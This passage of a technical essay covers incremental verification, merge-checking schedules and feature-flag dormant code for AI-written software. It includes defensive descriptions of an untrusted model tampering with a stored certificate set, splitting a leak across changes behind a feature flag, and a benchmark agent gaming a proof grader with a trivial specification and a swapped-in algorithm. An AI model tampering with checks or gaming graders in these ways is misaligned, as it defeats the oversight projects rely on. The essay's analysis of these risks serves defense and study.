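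*Incorporating Data Dependencies and Properties in Difference Verification with Conditions (Technical Report)* (Jakobs and Pollandt, 2023) avoids this mistake by examining paths through the new program, regardless of how the edit produced them. A detector compares the two versions and selects every path in the new one that might cause a violation on an input for which the old version had none. A verifier then checks only those paths. The detector may select too many paths, but it must never omit one that introduces a violation. Like a relative certificate, the result proves the new program safe only if the project has already proved the old one safe.

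A simple detector selects every path whose text differs from the old program. Jakobs and Pollandt's detector also looks for a matching path in the old program, one that takes similar branches, can run whenever the new path can, and reaches a violation no later. If it finds one, the new path cannot cause a new violation. In their example, the change deletes a minus sign from an assignment, but the program assigns a new value to the same variable before it reaches the assertion, so the verifier can skip that path. For the invoice application, the old program has no matching path that returns another user's invoice, so the verifier has to examine the new path.

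### Reusing what is known about a function

A checker can limit rechecking in a large codebase by storing a *summary* of each function, which describes the behavior its callers can see. When function f changes, the checker compares f's new body with the stored summary, using the summaries of the functions that f calls. If the body still fits, the check can stop, because f's callers relied only on the summary. Otherwise f needs a new summary, and the checker has to re-examine every function that calls f. If the summary of any of those functions changes, the checker re-examines that function's callers too.

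The capability sets from the Go example work this way. Suppose the report component calls save, whose summary is {"files"}. If a change makes save write files in a different format, its new body still fits the summary and the checker stops there. If the change makes save upload a copy to a server, the summary becomes {"files", "network"}. The checker then re-examines the report component and rejects the change because the policy bars that component from the network. It doesn't need to read the bodies of the other functions the component calls.

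*When Regression Verification Meets CEGAR* (2018) applies summaries to proofs about program states. In its example, the main procedure changes but inc, a procedure it calls, does not. The verifier proves the new version safe using the summaries of inc from the earlier run, without looking at inc's body. This kind of verifier starts with a rough description of the program's states and refines it when a proof fails, so it may work at a different level of detail in each run. A summary at the wrong level of detail may be of little use.

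Summaries also handle the earlier conflict between a weakened guarantee for the status function and a new caller. If the project merges the weaker guarantee first, the checker tests the new caller against it and rejects it. If the project merges the caller first, the checker rechecks every caller, including the new one, when the guarantee changes. This works only if the checker takes its list of callers from the merged program, because the branch that weakened the guarantee doesn't contain the new caller. The link files in the xv6 proof serve the same purpose.

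If f's new summary guarantees more than the old one and requires nothing extra, what the checker proved about f's callers is still true. A project can recheck them anyway, which is simpler and may make their summaries more precise. Callers may be in other modules, so the analysis by García-Contreras and colleagues goes through one module at a time, and when its result for an exported function changes, it puts the calls that depend on that result back in a queue. It treats modules with circular dependencies as a single module.

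### Reusing a verdict while its files stay the same

A coarser method records which files a verdict depended on and keeps the verdict until one of them changes. It requires no summaries, so it also works when the reader who gives the verdict cannot state exactly what the verdict relied on. Duarte and colleagues use this method in ABSENTIA, a tool in which language-model agents look for missing or incorrect access checks in web applications. The tool first lists the application's routes (the addresses and methods through which the application accepts requests). For each route, an agent works out what the code should guarantee and tries to describe a request that would violate that guarantee.

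When the application changes, ABSENTIA checks the files it used for each route's verdict and the files that those import. If all of them are byte-for-byte identical in the two versions, it keeps the verdict. Otherwise it analyzes the route again. In a test on 30 pairs of versions, it could reuse a median of 37 percent of its verdicts. It reused at least 70 percent in nine pairs and none in eight. In those eight pairs, the change had edited a file that most of the routes depended on.

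Reuse did not reduce the number of known vulnerabilities the tool found. It found 21 of the 30 with reuse and 19 when it analyzed everything, a difference within the variation between runs. But the test provides little evidence about staged violations, because each vulnerability in the benchmark is in a single route and none requires two routes to work together.

The signing service shows how this method can miss such a case. Suppose the project has merged B, and a reviewer has approved the report component after reading its file and everything it imports, including the cache. Change A then edits only the file for sign, which also imports the cache, so that sign writes the key to the cache. The report component doesn't import sign, so none of the files the reviewer read has changed. The approval therefore stays in force, and the service sends its key to the network.

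The approval depended on the fact that none of the files the reviewer had not read writes the key to the cache. An import list shows what a component uses, but not what else writes to the same place. A complete dependency set for this approval would include every file that might write to the cache, even files that do not exist yet. The closed-set rule avoids the problem because it examines every new edge in the graph, wherever it starts. ABSENTIA has a separate stage that looks for dangerous combinations of routes, so a project could rerun that stage after each change even where it keeps the verdicts on single routes.

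The verdicts are also weaker than certificates, and keeping them doesn't make them more reliable. ABSENTIA relies on a language model's judgment, and it never examines a route that is missing from its list. In the main evaluation, the list omitted the vulnerable route in 3 of the 30 cases.

Following dependencies across files can also use up most of the saving from incremental checking. *Scaling Symbolic Execution to Large Software Systems* (2024) discusses a bug finder that follows calls from one source file into another. The tool's main weakness is that it can give inconsistent results when developers run it incrementally. They could rerun it on all the affected files, but then the analysis would "no longer feel incremental". Some inconsistency is acceptable in a bug finder, but an incremental check used for a certificate must never accept a program that a full check with the same tools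 would show to be unsafe.

### Following the structure of the source code

Some incremental verifiers take their dependencies from the program's syntax tree, which shows how small pieces of code combine into statements, functions and finally the whole program. Each node stores a result that depends only on the results of the nodes directly below it. In *A Syntactic-Semantic Approach to Incremental Verification* (2018), Bianculli, Filieri and colleagues describe how to update these results after an edit. The tool rebuilds the smallest part of the tree that encloses the edit and computes its new result. If the result is unchanged, no other result can change. Otherwise, the tool recomputes only the nodes on the path from there to the root.

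For example, a tree for 5×4 + 2 + 6×7×8 stores the value of each part, with the total, 358, at the root. Replacing 6×7×8 with 8×42 changes that part of the tree but leaves its value at 336, so the update stops there. Replacing it with 7×8 changes the value to 56, so the tool recomputes the sums above it, up to the new total of 78, without recomputing 5×4.

For this to save time, the tool must also be able to start parsing in the middle of a file. Most grammars that programming tools use don't allow this. The researchers therefore use operator precedence grammars, in which the symbols on either side of a fragment are enough to determine how to parse it.

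*Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (Bianculli, Filieri and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a large subset of C. Each node now stores rules that describe what its code does and a list of proofs the verifier cannot finish yet. If a function calls another one defined elsewhere in the tree, the verifier suspends the proof and passes it upward until it reaches a node that contains both functions.

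In one example, the function swap in a list-sorting program can read through a null pointer. The function min calls swap, so the proof of min fails. After a programmer adds the missing null check to swap, the verifier recomputes the edited condition and the nodes above it. It also has to redo the proof of min, because swap has no written specification that would let the verifier check min without relying on swap's code.

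The method saves little when most of the proof work happens near the root, because those nodes need recomputing most often. This is common in code without annotations, where the verifier can start a proof only when it reaches a function definition or the whole program. To reduce this work, Bianculli and colleagues let each node combine several steps into one rule, much like a function summary. In the sorting example, one rule replaces five steps.

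A syntax tree can also expose the leak through the cache if each node stores the data-flow edges below it. Changes A and B are in different parts of the tree, but the lowest node that contains both, or a node above it, has every edge on the path from key to send. A node cannot discard an edge just because it is harmless within that node's part of the program, so the results near the root can become almost as large as the whole data-flow graph.

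### When an incremental check is enough

Sat(P) should mean the same thing whether the project proved it from scratch or updated an earlier proof. This requires a complete record of dependencies, stored results that the producer cannot change, a check against the merged program, and a recheck of callers whenever a summary changes. If any of these fails, a violation can get through even if the checker is correct.

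A stored result's complete dependencies include every fact whose change could make the result false. These may include build settings, library versions and feature flags as well as source files. They also include facts about what the code doesn't do, such as "nothing else writes to the cache". If the tool cannot determine what a result depends on, it must discard the result after every change. When the policy itself changes, the checker must add any new sources to the closed set, grow the set from there, and confirm that it contains none of the new sinks.

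Protecting the stored results is particularly important when an untrusted model writes the code. Suppose the project has accepted A and keeps the set {key, sign, cache} in an ordinary file in the repository. Along with change B, the model removes cache from the set in this file. The checker examines only the new edge, cache→report, and accepts it because it appears to start outside the set. The edge key→cache now leaves the set, but the checker doesn't look at it again because it is an old edge. A full check would examine every edge and detect the false certificate.

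Unlike the full check, the incremental check relies on the stored set being correct. In Albert and colleagues' design, the consumer keeps its own copy of the program and tables and updates them only after a successful check. A repository can do the same by storing the certificate, the hash of the tree it certifies, and the versions of the policy and tools where the model has no write access. The model may propose new entries, since the checker will examine them, but it must not overwrite old ones.

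The project must also compute the change for itself, by comparing the last certified tree with the merged one. If B's author reported that the new edge doesn't leave {key, sign}, that report is out of date once the project has merged A and stored the larger set. When one merge includes several changes, the checker must collect all their new edges before growing the set, so that the search can follow paths that use edges from any combination of the changes.

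## What re-proving costs and how often to do it

Incremental checking reduces the checker's work after a merge, but someone still has to find the proof and repair it when a later change breaks it, and a finished change has to wait while its check runs. These steps don't all slow the project equally. A model can search for a proof on its own branch for a day without delaying anyone else, but a two-hour check in a merge queue delays every change behind it.

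### Finding the proof

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can build verified repositories. It uses code from 43 real repositories, translated into Lean, a proof assistant that can also be used to write ordinary programs. The repositories have 743 functions and 2,705 specifications in total. In the main task, an agent has 90 minutes per repository to write every function and prove that the code meets every specification. The agent can edit files and run Lean as it works.

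The best configuration, GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, proved 87.3 percent of the specifications but completed only 27 repositories. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight and Claude Sonnet 5 completed two, partly because both ran out of time while still writing proofs. Every configuration failed on the same ten repositories, even in a second task that supplied the functions and required only proofs. Running the best configuration on the main task cost $2,865, or about $67 per repository.

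In one repository, a smart contract called piggybank, every agent configuration proved the same 17 of the 23 specifications and failed on the same six, in both tasks. Each of the 17 concerns a single call to the contract, such as the rule that only the owner can smash the piggy bank. The other six concern every state the blockchain can reach, or a whole history of calls. One of them requires the contract's recorded balance to match the money in its account. To prove it, an agent has to find an invariant that every possible step preserves, like the closed sets of program states described earlier. Many whole-codebase policies are of this kind. Agents can prove such invariants with more time and expert direction, as they did over 102 days for the xv6 kernel.

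Much of the work in a completed repository is reusable. Across the 82 complete solutions in both tasks, lemmas that the agents wrote themselves made up a median of more than 70 percent of the proof text, and 80 of the solutions used at least one lemma for several specifications. A project that has built up such lemmas can reuse them when it proves later changes. Vero doesn't measure how much work this saves, because it has no tasks in which an agent maintains an existing proof.

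A model that writes both the code and the proof can also choose code that is easy to prove. In five cases, an agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications. It proved all 250 specifications for those cases, compared with 201 when it had to use the original algorithms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much speed the project can give up.

Some apparent successes were worthless. While developing the benchmark, Ye and colleagues found a solution to a shortest-path problem that defined the function as any answer that satisfies the specification, which made the proof trivial. The solution then used a Lean feature to substitute a real algorithm when the program ran. That algorithm gave the right answer on 20,440 test graphs, but the proof did not cover it. The grader now rejects any implementation that uses this feature.

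### Repairing a proof after a harmless edit

A proof can break even when the program's behavior stays the same. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) made 458 altered versions of short Lean programs and used Lean to confirm that each behaved like its original. They then rechecked the original proofs, unchanged, against the altered programs.

One type of edit moves a function's body into a new helper function, which the original function then calls. Many proofs begin by replacing the function's name with its definition and simplifying the result. After the edit, that definition is only a call to the helper, so there is nothing to simplify and the proof fails. The handwritten proofs supplied with the benchmark still worked after this edit 2.2 percent of the time, and proofs by three specialized models between 10 and 25 percent of the time.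 All the proofs still worked after a more superficial edit that stored the function's result in a temporary variable before returning it.

Most failures caused by moving code into a helper were easy to repair. Mandiga and Li's predefined edits, which change one identifier in the proof, fixed 109 of the 139 failures they were designed for. The handwritten proofs concern very simple programs, with a median length of one line, so the result may not hold for a large codebase. The 35-minute median for xv6 suggests that repairs in a large codebase can take much longer.

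Verifiers that rely on an SMT solver have a different problem, which is that an irrelevant edit can turn a quick success into a timeout. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, including formulas about numbers and memory. The verifier turns each claim about the code into such a formula, and the solver uses rules of thumb to search for an answer, so a small change to the formula can send the search in another direction. *Robustness Testing of Intermediate Verifiers* (2018) shows a small program that passes or fails verification depending on the order of two unrelated declarations. After several verification teams had complained of this instability, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues developed a tool to measure it, which they present in *Mariposa*.

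More recently, in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) gave two widely used solvers 60,000 reordered queries. They changed only the order of the statements in each query, which doesn't affect the answer. They called a query unstable if the standard deviation of its running times was at least as large as their mean. Where some versions timed out, they used the share that the solver finished instead. Between 0 and 29 percent of queries were unstable, depending on the solver, the source of the queries and their difficulty. The solver Z3 had the highest figure, on difficult queries from model checking, a method that searches a program's possible states, but only 8 percent of randomly chosen queries from the same source were unstable for Z3. Among queries that never timed out, those that took longer to solve tended to vary more in running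 time.

At a merge gate, this instability wastes time but does not let bad code through, because the gate rejects a change when the solver times out. The rejection may puzzle the change's author, who may have edited nothing related to the failed proof. *Cazamariposas* reports an automatic tool that repairs 70 percent of unstable queries. A project can also avoid much of the problem by storing the certificate instead of searching for it again. For example, if a change only renames a function, the closed set from the last version is still valid once the checker updates the name.

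### Checking every change at Facebook

The security analyzer Zoncolan shows how little time and hardware it can take to check a very large codebase. It looks for paths from sources to sinks in Facebook's web code, much as a check of the signing key would look for paths from the key to the network. Facebook's *Zoncolan* (2019) reports that the tool could analyze more than 100 million lines from a cold start in less than 30 minutes. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* adds that this was on one server with 24 processor cores. The abstract of an earlier ECOOP talk, *Static analysis for security at the Facebook scale* (2016), put a full run at 13 minutes.

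Zoncolan computes a summary of each function and combines the summaries along the call graph, so it can analyze many functions in parallel. At 30 minutes per run, a project with 300 merges a day would need 150 server-hours a day, or about six servers, to analyze every merged version from scratch. For a policy this simple, a project may not need incremental checking. But Zoncolan is a bug finder, and its developers knew of about 11 vulnerabilities it had missed despite having a rule for them. A sound analysis would have to cover the cases that Zoncolan leaves out, which could take longer or cause more false alarms.

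Facebook's other analyzer, Infer, does use incremental checking. *Moving Fast with Software Verification* (Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues) describes how it worked on the company's mobile apps. A nightly full analysis, which could take more than four hours, stored a specification for each function. When a developer submitted a diff, Infer reanalyzed only the edited functions and those that depended on them, and it had to comment within ten minutes on average. The 2019 account gives a target of 15 to 20 minutes, which includes fetching and building the code.

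Whether developers acted on a report depended heavily on when they received it. When Facebook first used Infer, it ran the tool overnight and assigned 20 to 30 of the reported issues to developers, who fixed almost none of them. It then had Infer comment on each diff during code review, and the fix rate rose to over 70 percent, with the same analysis and the same rate of false alarms. Developers explained that a report about old code made them drop what they were doing and often went to someone who no longer worked on that code. This was a before-and-after comparison with a small first group, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

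Zoncolan's results show why a project needs both kinds of check. Over six months, its checks on individual diffs stopped 211 severe security issues, and its analysis of the main branch found another 122. The main-branch analysis used every rule, whereas only about a third of the rule categories were precise enough to run on diffs. The main-branch analysis also applied new rules to old code, which a check on new changes cannot do.

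A gate that blocks merges doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to fix reported violations, because a change can't merge until it passes. The low fix rate is a problem for checks that run after the merge. An AI model may return to old work more easily than a person, but the project still has to work out which change caused the violation and decide who should repair it.

### How much incremental checking saves

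Published speed-ups vary widely. *Incremental Bidirectional Typing via Order Maintenance* (2025) reports that updating a program's type errors after each edit was 276 times faster overall than rechecking the whole program. *An Incremental Algorithm for Algebraic Program Analysis* (2024) reports a larger gain for an analysis of constant-time execution, the property that a program's running time does not depend on its secrets. For one program, an update after a small change took 1.1 milliseconds, about 2,200 times faster than the full analysis, which took 2.5 seconds. *Continuous Flow Analysis to Detect Security Problems* (2019) reports total update times from under a second to almost 13 seconds for security flows in applications.

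Other analyses gain much less from running incrementally. *Scaling Inter-procedural Dataflow Analysis on the Cloud* measured an analysis that determines which pointers in the Linux kernel can refer to the same memory. A full run took about 22 minutes on 350 cloud workers. Incremental runs took 10 minutes on average on 270 workers, only about twice as fast. For the much smaller web server Httpd, incremental analysis cut the time by three-quarters.

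The speed-up depends mostly on how far the effects of a change spread. Bianculli and colleagues measured speed-ups from 1.06 to 109.64 times with their syntax-tree method, including two for changes to the same program. One change merged two functions that rearrange a search tree. The program calls these functions constantly, and they had no written contracts, so the verifier had to work through the new function again at every call and was only 1.41 times faster. The other change rewrote a loop in a function that finds the smallest element. This had little effect elsewhere, and the verifier was 28.55 times faster. An average over many small edits may therefore be a poor guide to a project's total verification time, since a few changes with wide effects can account for most of it.

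### An invented example with 300 merges a day

Suppose a project merges 300 changes a day, and a full check of its whole-codebase certificate takes two hours on one machine. Checking every merged version in full would take 600 machine-hours a day. A merge queue that checked one version at a time could handle only 12 merges a day.

Now suppose the project uses incremental checking. For 95 percent of merges, the check takes 1 minute. The other 5 percent change an interface that much of the code depends on, and their checks take 70 minutes. The mean is

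0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 70 = 4.45 minutes.

That comes to about 22 machine-hours a day, a 96 percent reduction. Interface changes account for 3.5 of the 4.45 minutes, or 79 percent. Making the one-minute checks twice as fast would cut the total by about a tenth, while halving the number of interface changes would cut it by almost two-fifths.

A queue that runs these checks one after another would be busy 93 percent of the time. This may look like an efficient use of the machine, but it causes long waits, because about 15 merges a day each block the queue for 70 minutes. Let λ be the number of merges that arrive per minute, S the time a check takes, and ρ the share of the time that the queue is busy. If merges arrive at random around the clock, a standard result from queueing theory gives

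mean wait = λ × mean(S²) / (2 × (1 − ρ)).

Here λ is 300/1,440, or about 0.208, and mean(S²) is 0.95 × 1² + 0.05 × 70², or about 246. With ρ at 0.927, the mean wait before a check starts is about 351 minutes (nearly six hours). If only 3 percent of merges changed an interface, the queue would be busy 64 percent of the time and the mean wait would fall to 43 minutes. Keeping interfaces stable would therefore help this project more than speeding up the checker for ordinary changes.

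### Choosing when to check

A project can check less often if it accepts that a violation may be live for a while. A staged violation goes live only with the merge that completes it. If change A is merged into the signing service in January and change B in June, the key is safe until June, and the checking schedule determines how long the leak can go unnoticed after that.

The table compares schedules for the invented project, assuming its merges are exactly 4.8 minutes apart. The last column gives the longest time a violation can stay on the main branch before a check reports it.

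| Schedule | Machine-hours per day | Wait before merging | Longest unnoticed violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full check before every merge | 600 | 2 hours, with 25 checks running at once | none |
| Incremental check before every merge | 22 | 1 or 70 minutes, plus the queue | none, if the dependency record is complete |
| Full check of each batch of ten, before merging | 60 | up to 2 hours 43 minutes | none |
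| Full check of each batch of ten, after merging | 60 | none | 2 hours 43 minutes |
| Full check every night | 2 | none | 26 hours |
| Full check before a release every two weeks | 0.14 | none | 14 days and 2 hours |

Running the full check before every merge means running 25 checks at once, because 25 changes arrive during the two hours each check takes. If one change fails, the queue may have to restart the checks on up to 24 changes behind it.

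Batches reduce the number of runs by a factor of ten, but a failed batch doesn't show which merge caused the failure. The version before the batch passes and the version after it fails, so the project can check the version in the middle, keep the half that still begins with a pass and ends with a failure, and repeat. For ten merges, this takes up to four more runs, or eight hours if each run has to wait for the previous one. The search finds the merge that completed the violation, although undoing an earlier change that contributed to it may also remove the leak.

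Finding the merge that broke the policy takes longer when checks are less frequent. A nightly check covers 300 merges and may need nine more runs, which take 18 hours. A check before a release covers 4,200 merges and may need 13 more, which take 26 hours. A project can end the exposure sooner by reverting to the last certified version, but it loses everything merged since.

How much exposure is tolerable depends on when the code reaches its users. In the period Calcagno and colleagues describe, Facebook updated its website twice a day, so a nightly check could have let a leak go live before anyone noticed. For its mobile apps, Facebook froze a release candidate every two weeks and had employees use it for another two weeks before releasing it to the public. A full check at the freeze would keep a violation out of the public release, even if it had been on the main branch for days. This works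 only if nobody runs the main branch with real secrets. For a policy that protects a signing key, even a short exposure can be too long, because the project then has to replace the key.

For most projects of this size, the best schedule is an incremental check before every merge and a full check every night. In the invented example, this takes about 24 machine-hours a day. The incremental check blocks staged violations before they merge. If it misses one because of an incomplete dependency record, the full check finds it within 26 hours.

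The nightly run also removes imprecision that builds up in the stored results. *Interactive Abstract Interpretation* (2022) compares repeated incremental analysis with fresh runs on sequences of real commits. In two sequences of 14 commits, the incremental results became less precise than the fresh ones at more than 60 percent of program points, in one of them after only two updates. Part of the difference may come from how the comparison treats memory the program no longer uses. Imprecise results cause false rejections, as does a closed set that the project never shrinks.

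### How AI-written code changes the cost

AI coding tools increase the number of merges. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume rose 3.1-fold, and the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The researchers attribute only part of this to AI, cautiously estimating a 1.46-fold increase per developer. The company gave its engineers unlimited access to the tools, so other firms may see smaller increases.

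If the invented project's merges rose by the same factor of 2.09, it would have 627 a day. Full checks would take 1,254 machine-hours and incremental ones 46.5, which most companies could still afford. But the single queue would need almost two days to process each day's merges. It can handle at most 323 a day, so even the number of merges in the cautious estimate would overload it. To keep up with 627 while checking one change at a time, the project would have to keep interface changes below 1.9 percent of merges. Otherwise it would have to run several checks at once and restart some of them whenever a change fails.

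More merges also create more opportunities for staged violations. A day with 300 merges has 44,850 possible pairs, while a day with 627 has 196,251, which is 4.4 times as many. If every pair were equally likely to complete a violation, doubling the day's merges would more than quadruple the violations among them.

People are reading less of the code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share of reverted changes did not rise, but that is weak evidence about security because a leak can go unnoticed for a long time. With fewer human reviews, automatic checks have to catch more of the problems that reviewers might once have caught.

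AI also makes proofs easier to write and repair, which favors whole-codebase certificates. When a proof took years of expert work, few projects could consider redoing it after each change. Now many agents can attempt repairs at once, each on its own branch. But if a repair takes 35 minutes and the project merges 627 changes a day, about 15 other changes will merge before the agent finishes. If 5 percent of merges change an interface, the chance that at least one of those 15 does is about 54 percent. If the proof depends on that interface, the agent has to repair it again.

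## Code that is merged now and activated later

Much of the code in a repository does not run yet. Developers often merge an unfinished feature behind a *feature flag* that is turned off. The flag is a switch that the program reads to decide whether to use the new code. Code that is in the repository but cannot run in the current configuration is *dormant*. Dormant code can pass under either kind of certificate without any limit on what it will do once somebody turns it on.

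### Proofs about code that never runs

A safety policy requires every step of every run to be permitted. If no run reaches a piece of code, that code contributes no steps, and the policy holds whatever the code contains. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true. Suppose a change adds this line to the signing service:

if metrics then send(key)

As long as metrics is false, the service behaves the same with or without this line. A whole-codebase certificate for that configuration is no harder to prove than before. A relative certificate is even easier, because Sat(P) ⇒ Sat(P + D) holds for any dormant code D and can be proved without reading D. Noninterference doesn't help either, because it compares runs and the line doesn't change them.

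A check on the change's text would catch this line, because a rule such as "no line passes the key to send" applies whether or not the line can run. But the text check would miss a leak split across different changes, and a whole-program check finds such a leak only in code that it assumes can run.

Large projects keep a lot of dormant code for a long time. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) reports 155 active flags in Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, and 403 in the development platform GitLab. The median flag lasted 734 days in Kubernetes and 185 in GitLab, and both projects added flags faster than they removed them. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) reports over 56,000 flags at the delivery company DoorDash, with about 2,300 new ones every month. In the invented project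 with 300 merges a day, 55,500 changes would arrive during GitLab's median of 185 days. The program may therefore have changed a lot between the time a flag's code is written and the time somebody turns the flag on.

### A flag in the signing service

Suppose the signing service merges change A and then change B, but B's edge, cache→report, is behind a flag called metrics, which is off. Months later, change C turns metrics on without editing any code. The table shows what four checkers do.

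| Checker | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated, looking only at the changed lines | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Whole program, flag read as off, configuration outside the certificate | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Whole program, flag read at its actual value, configuration inside the certificate | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Whole program, flag treated as unknown | accepts | rejects | has nothing to activate |

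The isolated checker misses the leak as before, and C gives it no edges to examine.

The second checker keeps the closed set {key, sign, cache} after A. When B arrives, the tool that extracts the graph leaves out cache→report because the flag is off, so the set is still closed. C then changes a setting that the certificate doesn't mention. If the flag's value is stored on a separate server, the files and their hash stay the same, and the certificate still appears to match. A nightly full check would also read the flag as off, so the service could go on sending its key indefinitely.

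The third checker certifies a program together with its configuration. Sat(P, f) means that program P satisfies the policy under configuration f. After B, the project has a proof for metrics = off. C would set metrics = on, which needs a new proof. The checker applies the update rule to the edge cache→report, as it would for a code change, and rejects C. A chain of relative certificates works the same way if it has a link for every change to P or f.

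The fourth checker includes every edge that some setting of the flags would allow, so it finds the leak when B arrives, while B's author can still correct it. The third checker finds it only when C arrives, and C's author may know nothing about the cache.

An untrusted model could also deliberately split a leak like this across changes. Experiments in 2026 found that checks on single additions can miss violations that an attacker spreads over several. The flag helps the attacker further, because the last change can look like routine administration.

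A flag may also have more than one value at a time. At DoorDash, the code that reads a flag can pass along a user's ID or country, so a feature can be on for some users and off for others. Once metrics is on for one user, a certificate for metrics = off no longer describes the service.

### Treating every flag as unknown

This way of covering dormant code takes the least computation, since it needs only one search of a slightly larger graph, but it can raise false alarms. Suppose A is also behind a flag, called caching. Operators use caching only in production and metrics only on test machines, so no machine has both on. The graph still contains the path key→cache→report→send, so the checker rejects a safe program.

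*Applying Declarative Analysis to Software Product Line Models* (2021) explains that researchers call the union of all features the "150% representation" because generally no valid product includes them all. A checker that treats every flag as unknown examines this combined program, which may be impossible to run. Adding flags increases the number of combinations that exist only in the graph.

### Covering all configurations at once

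Checking each permitted configuration separately would avoid those false alarms, but 30 independent flags give 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) configurations, which would take about 34 years to check at one second each.

*Variability-aware analysis* avoids this by searching the graph once and recording the flag settings under which each path exists. It works as follows:

1. Give each edge a *presence condition*, a formula that is true when the edge exists.
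2. Along a path, join the conditions with "and".
3. Where several paths reach the same node, join their conditions with "or".
4. Drop any path whose condition contradicts itself or the *feature model*, a formula that describes the permitted combinations of flags.

In the signing service, the edge key→cache exists only when caching is on, and cache→report exists only when metrics is on. The edge report→send always exists. The search therefore finds a path from key to send only when both are on (caching ∧ metrics). If the feature model forbids that combination, no allowed configuration leaks the key and the program passes. Otherwise, the analysis reports which configurations leak it.

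In *SPLLIFT* (2013), Bodden, Tolêdo and colleagues describe a program that stores a secret in x and later prints y. It has three compile-time options. F sets x to zero, G copies x to y through a function, and H makes that function return zero. The program prints the secret only if G is on and F and H are off (¬F ∧ G ∧ ¬H). The SPLLIFT analysis finds this condition in one pass, without testing all eight configurations. If the project only builds programs in which F and G are both on or both off, the leak cannot occur.

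A closed set can carry the same information. The producer gives each node x a condition c(x), which must be true in every configuration where a source can reach x. The checker confirms that:

1. c(x) is true for every source.
2. For every edge x→y with presence condition e, c(x) ∧ e implies c(y).
3. For every sink, c(x) contradicts the feature model.

In each permitted configuration, the nodes whose conditions are true form an ordinary closed set, so a single certificate can represent over a billion closed sets. The checker has to test logical implications instead of single bits, which is harder in principle but easy when the formulas are short.

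The conditions that put vulnerable code into a build may often involve only a few options. Paixão, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Detection of Configuration-Specific Security Vulnerabilities via Patch Analysis*, took patches for known vulnerabilities and calculated which compile-time options include the affected code in a build. The conditions involved an average of 1.84 options for the Linux kernel and 3.23 for the video software FFmpeg, and analyzing a Linux patch took about 47 milliseconds. Some conditions were longer. For example, one FFmpeg file is included if any of 51 options is on. A leak that passes through several files may also have a longer condition than any single file does.

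Analyzing all configurations together can be much faster than checking them one at a time. Bodden and colleagues tested this on BerkeleyDB, a database library with 84,000 lines and 39 options that affect the code they analyzed, giving about 550 billion combinations. Building the call graph took seven and a half minutes, and three analyses of all the combinations then took between 24 seconds and 12 minutes each. The researchers roughly estimated that checking one configuration at a time would have taken years. Covering all of them took 14 to 43 percent longer than their average for a single configuration. They measured each analysis once, and running times varied considerably.

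*Variability-Aware Datalog* (Shahin and Chechik, 2019) builds the method into a general engine that derives facts from rules, such as "if there is an edge from x to y and a path from y to z, there is a path from x to z". On five sets of facts from Java programs, the conditions added at most 7 percent to the running time and about 34 percent to the size of the database.

Neither result guarantees a fast analysis. Both tools store conditions as binary decision diagrams, a compact form in which contradictions are easy to detect, but Shahin and Chechik note that building one can take time exponential in the number of flags. *Fast Static Analyses of Software Product Lines* (2021) warns that analyzing all variants together can exceed the available memory. *Variability Abstractions* (2015) proposes simplifying the variants first, which makes the analysis faster but less precise. A certificate can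 rely on the simplified analysis only if the simplification keeps every possible path, though it may add others.

These methods can also miss leaks when flags change while the program runs. Suppose the feature model forbids having caching and metrics on together. An operator turns caching on, and the service copies the key into the cache. Later, the operator turns caching off and metrics on. Both configurations are permitted, but the cache still holds the key, and the service sends it. The analysis dropped this path because it treats each flag as fixed along the whole path. That is reasonable for compile-time options, since changing them produces a new program that starts with empty memory. For run-time flags, the project has to either clear stored data whenever a flag changes or treat the flag as unknown.

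### Banning unused code

If every line can run in the current configuration, a proof about all runs covers every line. A project could therefore refuse code that cannot run yet and require developers to delete code they stop using.

This would remove the main benefits of flags. Developers could no longer merge a large feature in small pieces before it is ready, or turn off a faulty feature without deploying new code. A tool also can't find all unused code, because whether a condition can ever be true is undecidable in general. A milder rule would let a flag stay for a limited time.

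DoorDash calls a flag stale if nobody has modified it for 90 days, the code still refers to it, and nobody has retired or exempted it. It had 1,659 such flags in May 2026. Its engineers estimate that removing one by hand takes one to two hours. Chandratre and Datar built a system in which language-model agents do this work, and tested it on 50 flags. The agents produced usable changes for 45 of them, averaging $4.79 and 13.8 minutes per flag. At that price, removing all the stale flags would cost about $7,900. In the other five, the agent missed one or two links in a long chain of calls and left some dead code.

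Removing a flag can also activate dormant code, because it makes one of the flag's two branches permanent. The default in the source code may differ from the value in production, so a tool that reads only the source can choose the wrong branch. If the tool removed the metrics flag as though it were on, the signing service would start adding the cache to its reports. DoorDash's agents look up the production value, and an engineer confirms it before the agents edit anything. A change that removes a flag still needs a certificate, like any other change.

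### Certifying every activation

A project can keep its dormant code and put the configuration inside the certificate, as the third checker does. Turning on a flag then has to pass the same check as a code change.

The certificate has to name its configuration because a vulnerability may be present in some builds and not others. Of the 1,057 Linux vulnerabilities that Paixão and colleagues could analyze, only 66, or about 6 percent, affected every possible build. One flaw, in the code for the network protocol SCTP, received the highest severity score, 10.0, but that code is present only in kernels built with SCTP support, which was off by default on the main processor types. A proof about the default build could have been correct without ruling out the flaw for an operator who had turned on SCTP.

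The main drawback is that activating a flag, which normally takes effect at once, has to wait for a certification check. This delay is a serious problem for an emergency switch, so the project should certify the fallback configuration in advance. The fallback needs its own check because turning a feature off can be unsafe. If the invoice application's ownership check is behind a flag, turning that flag off gives every logged-in user access to every invoice.

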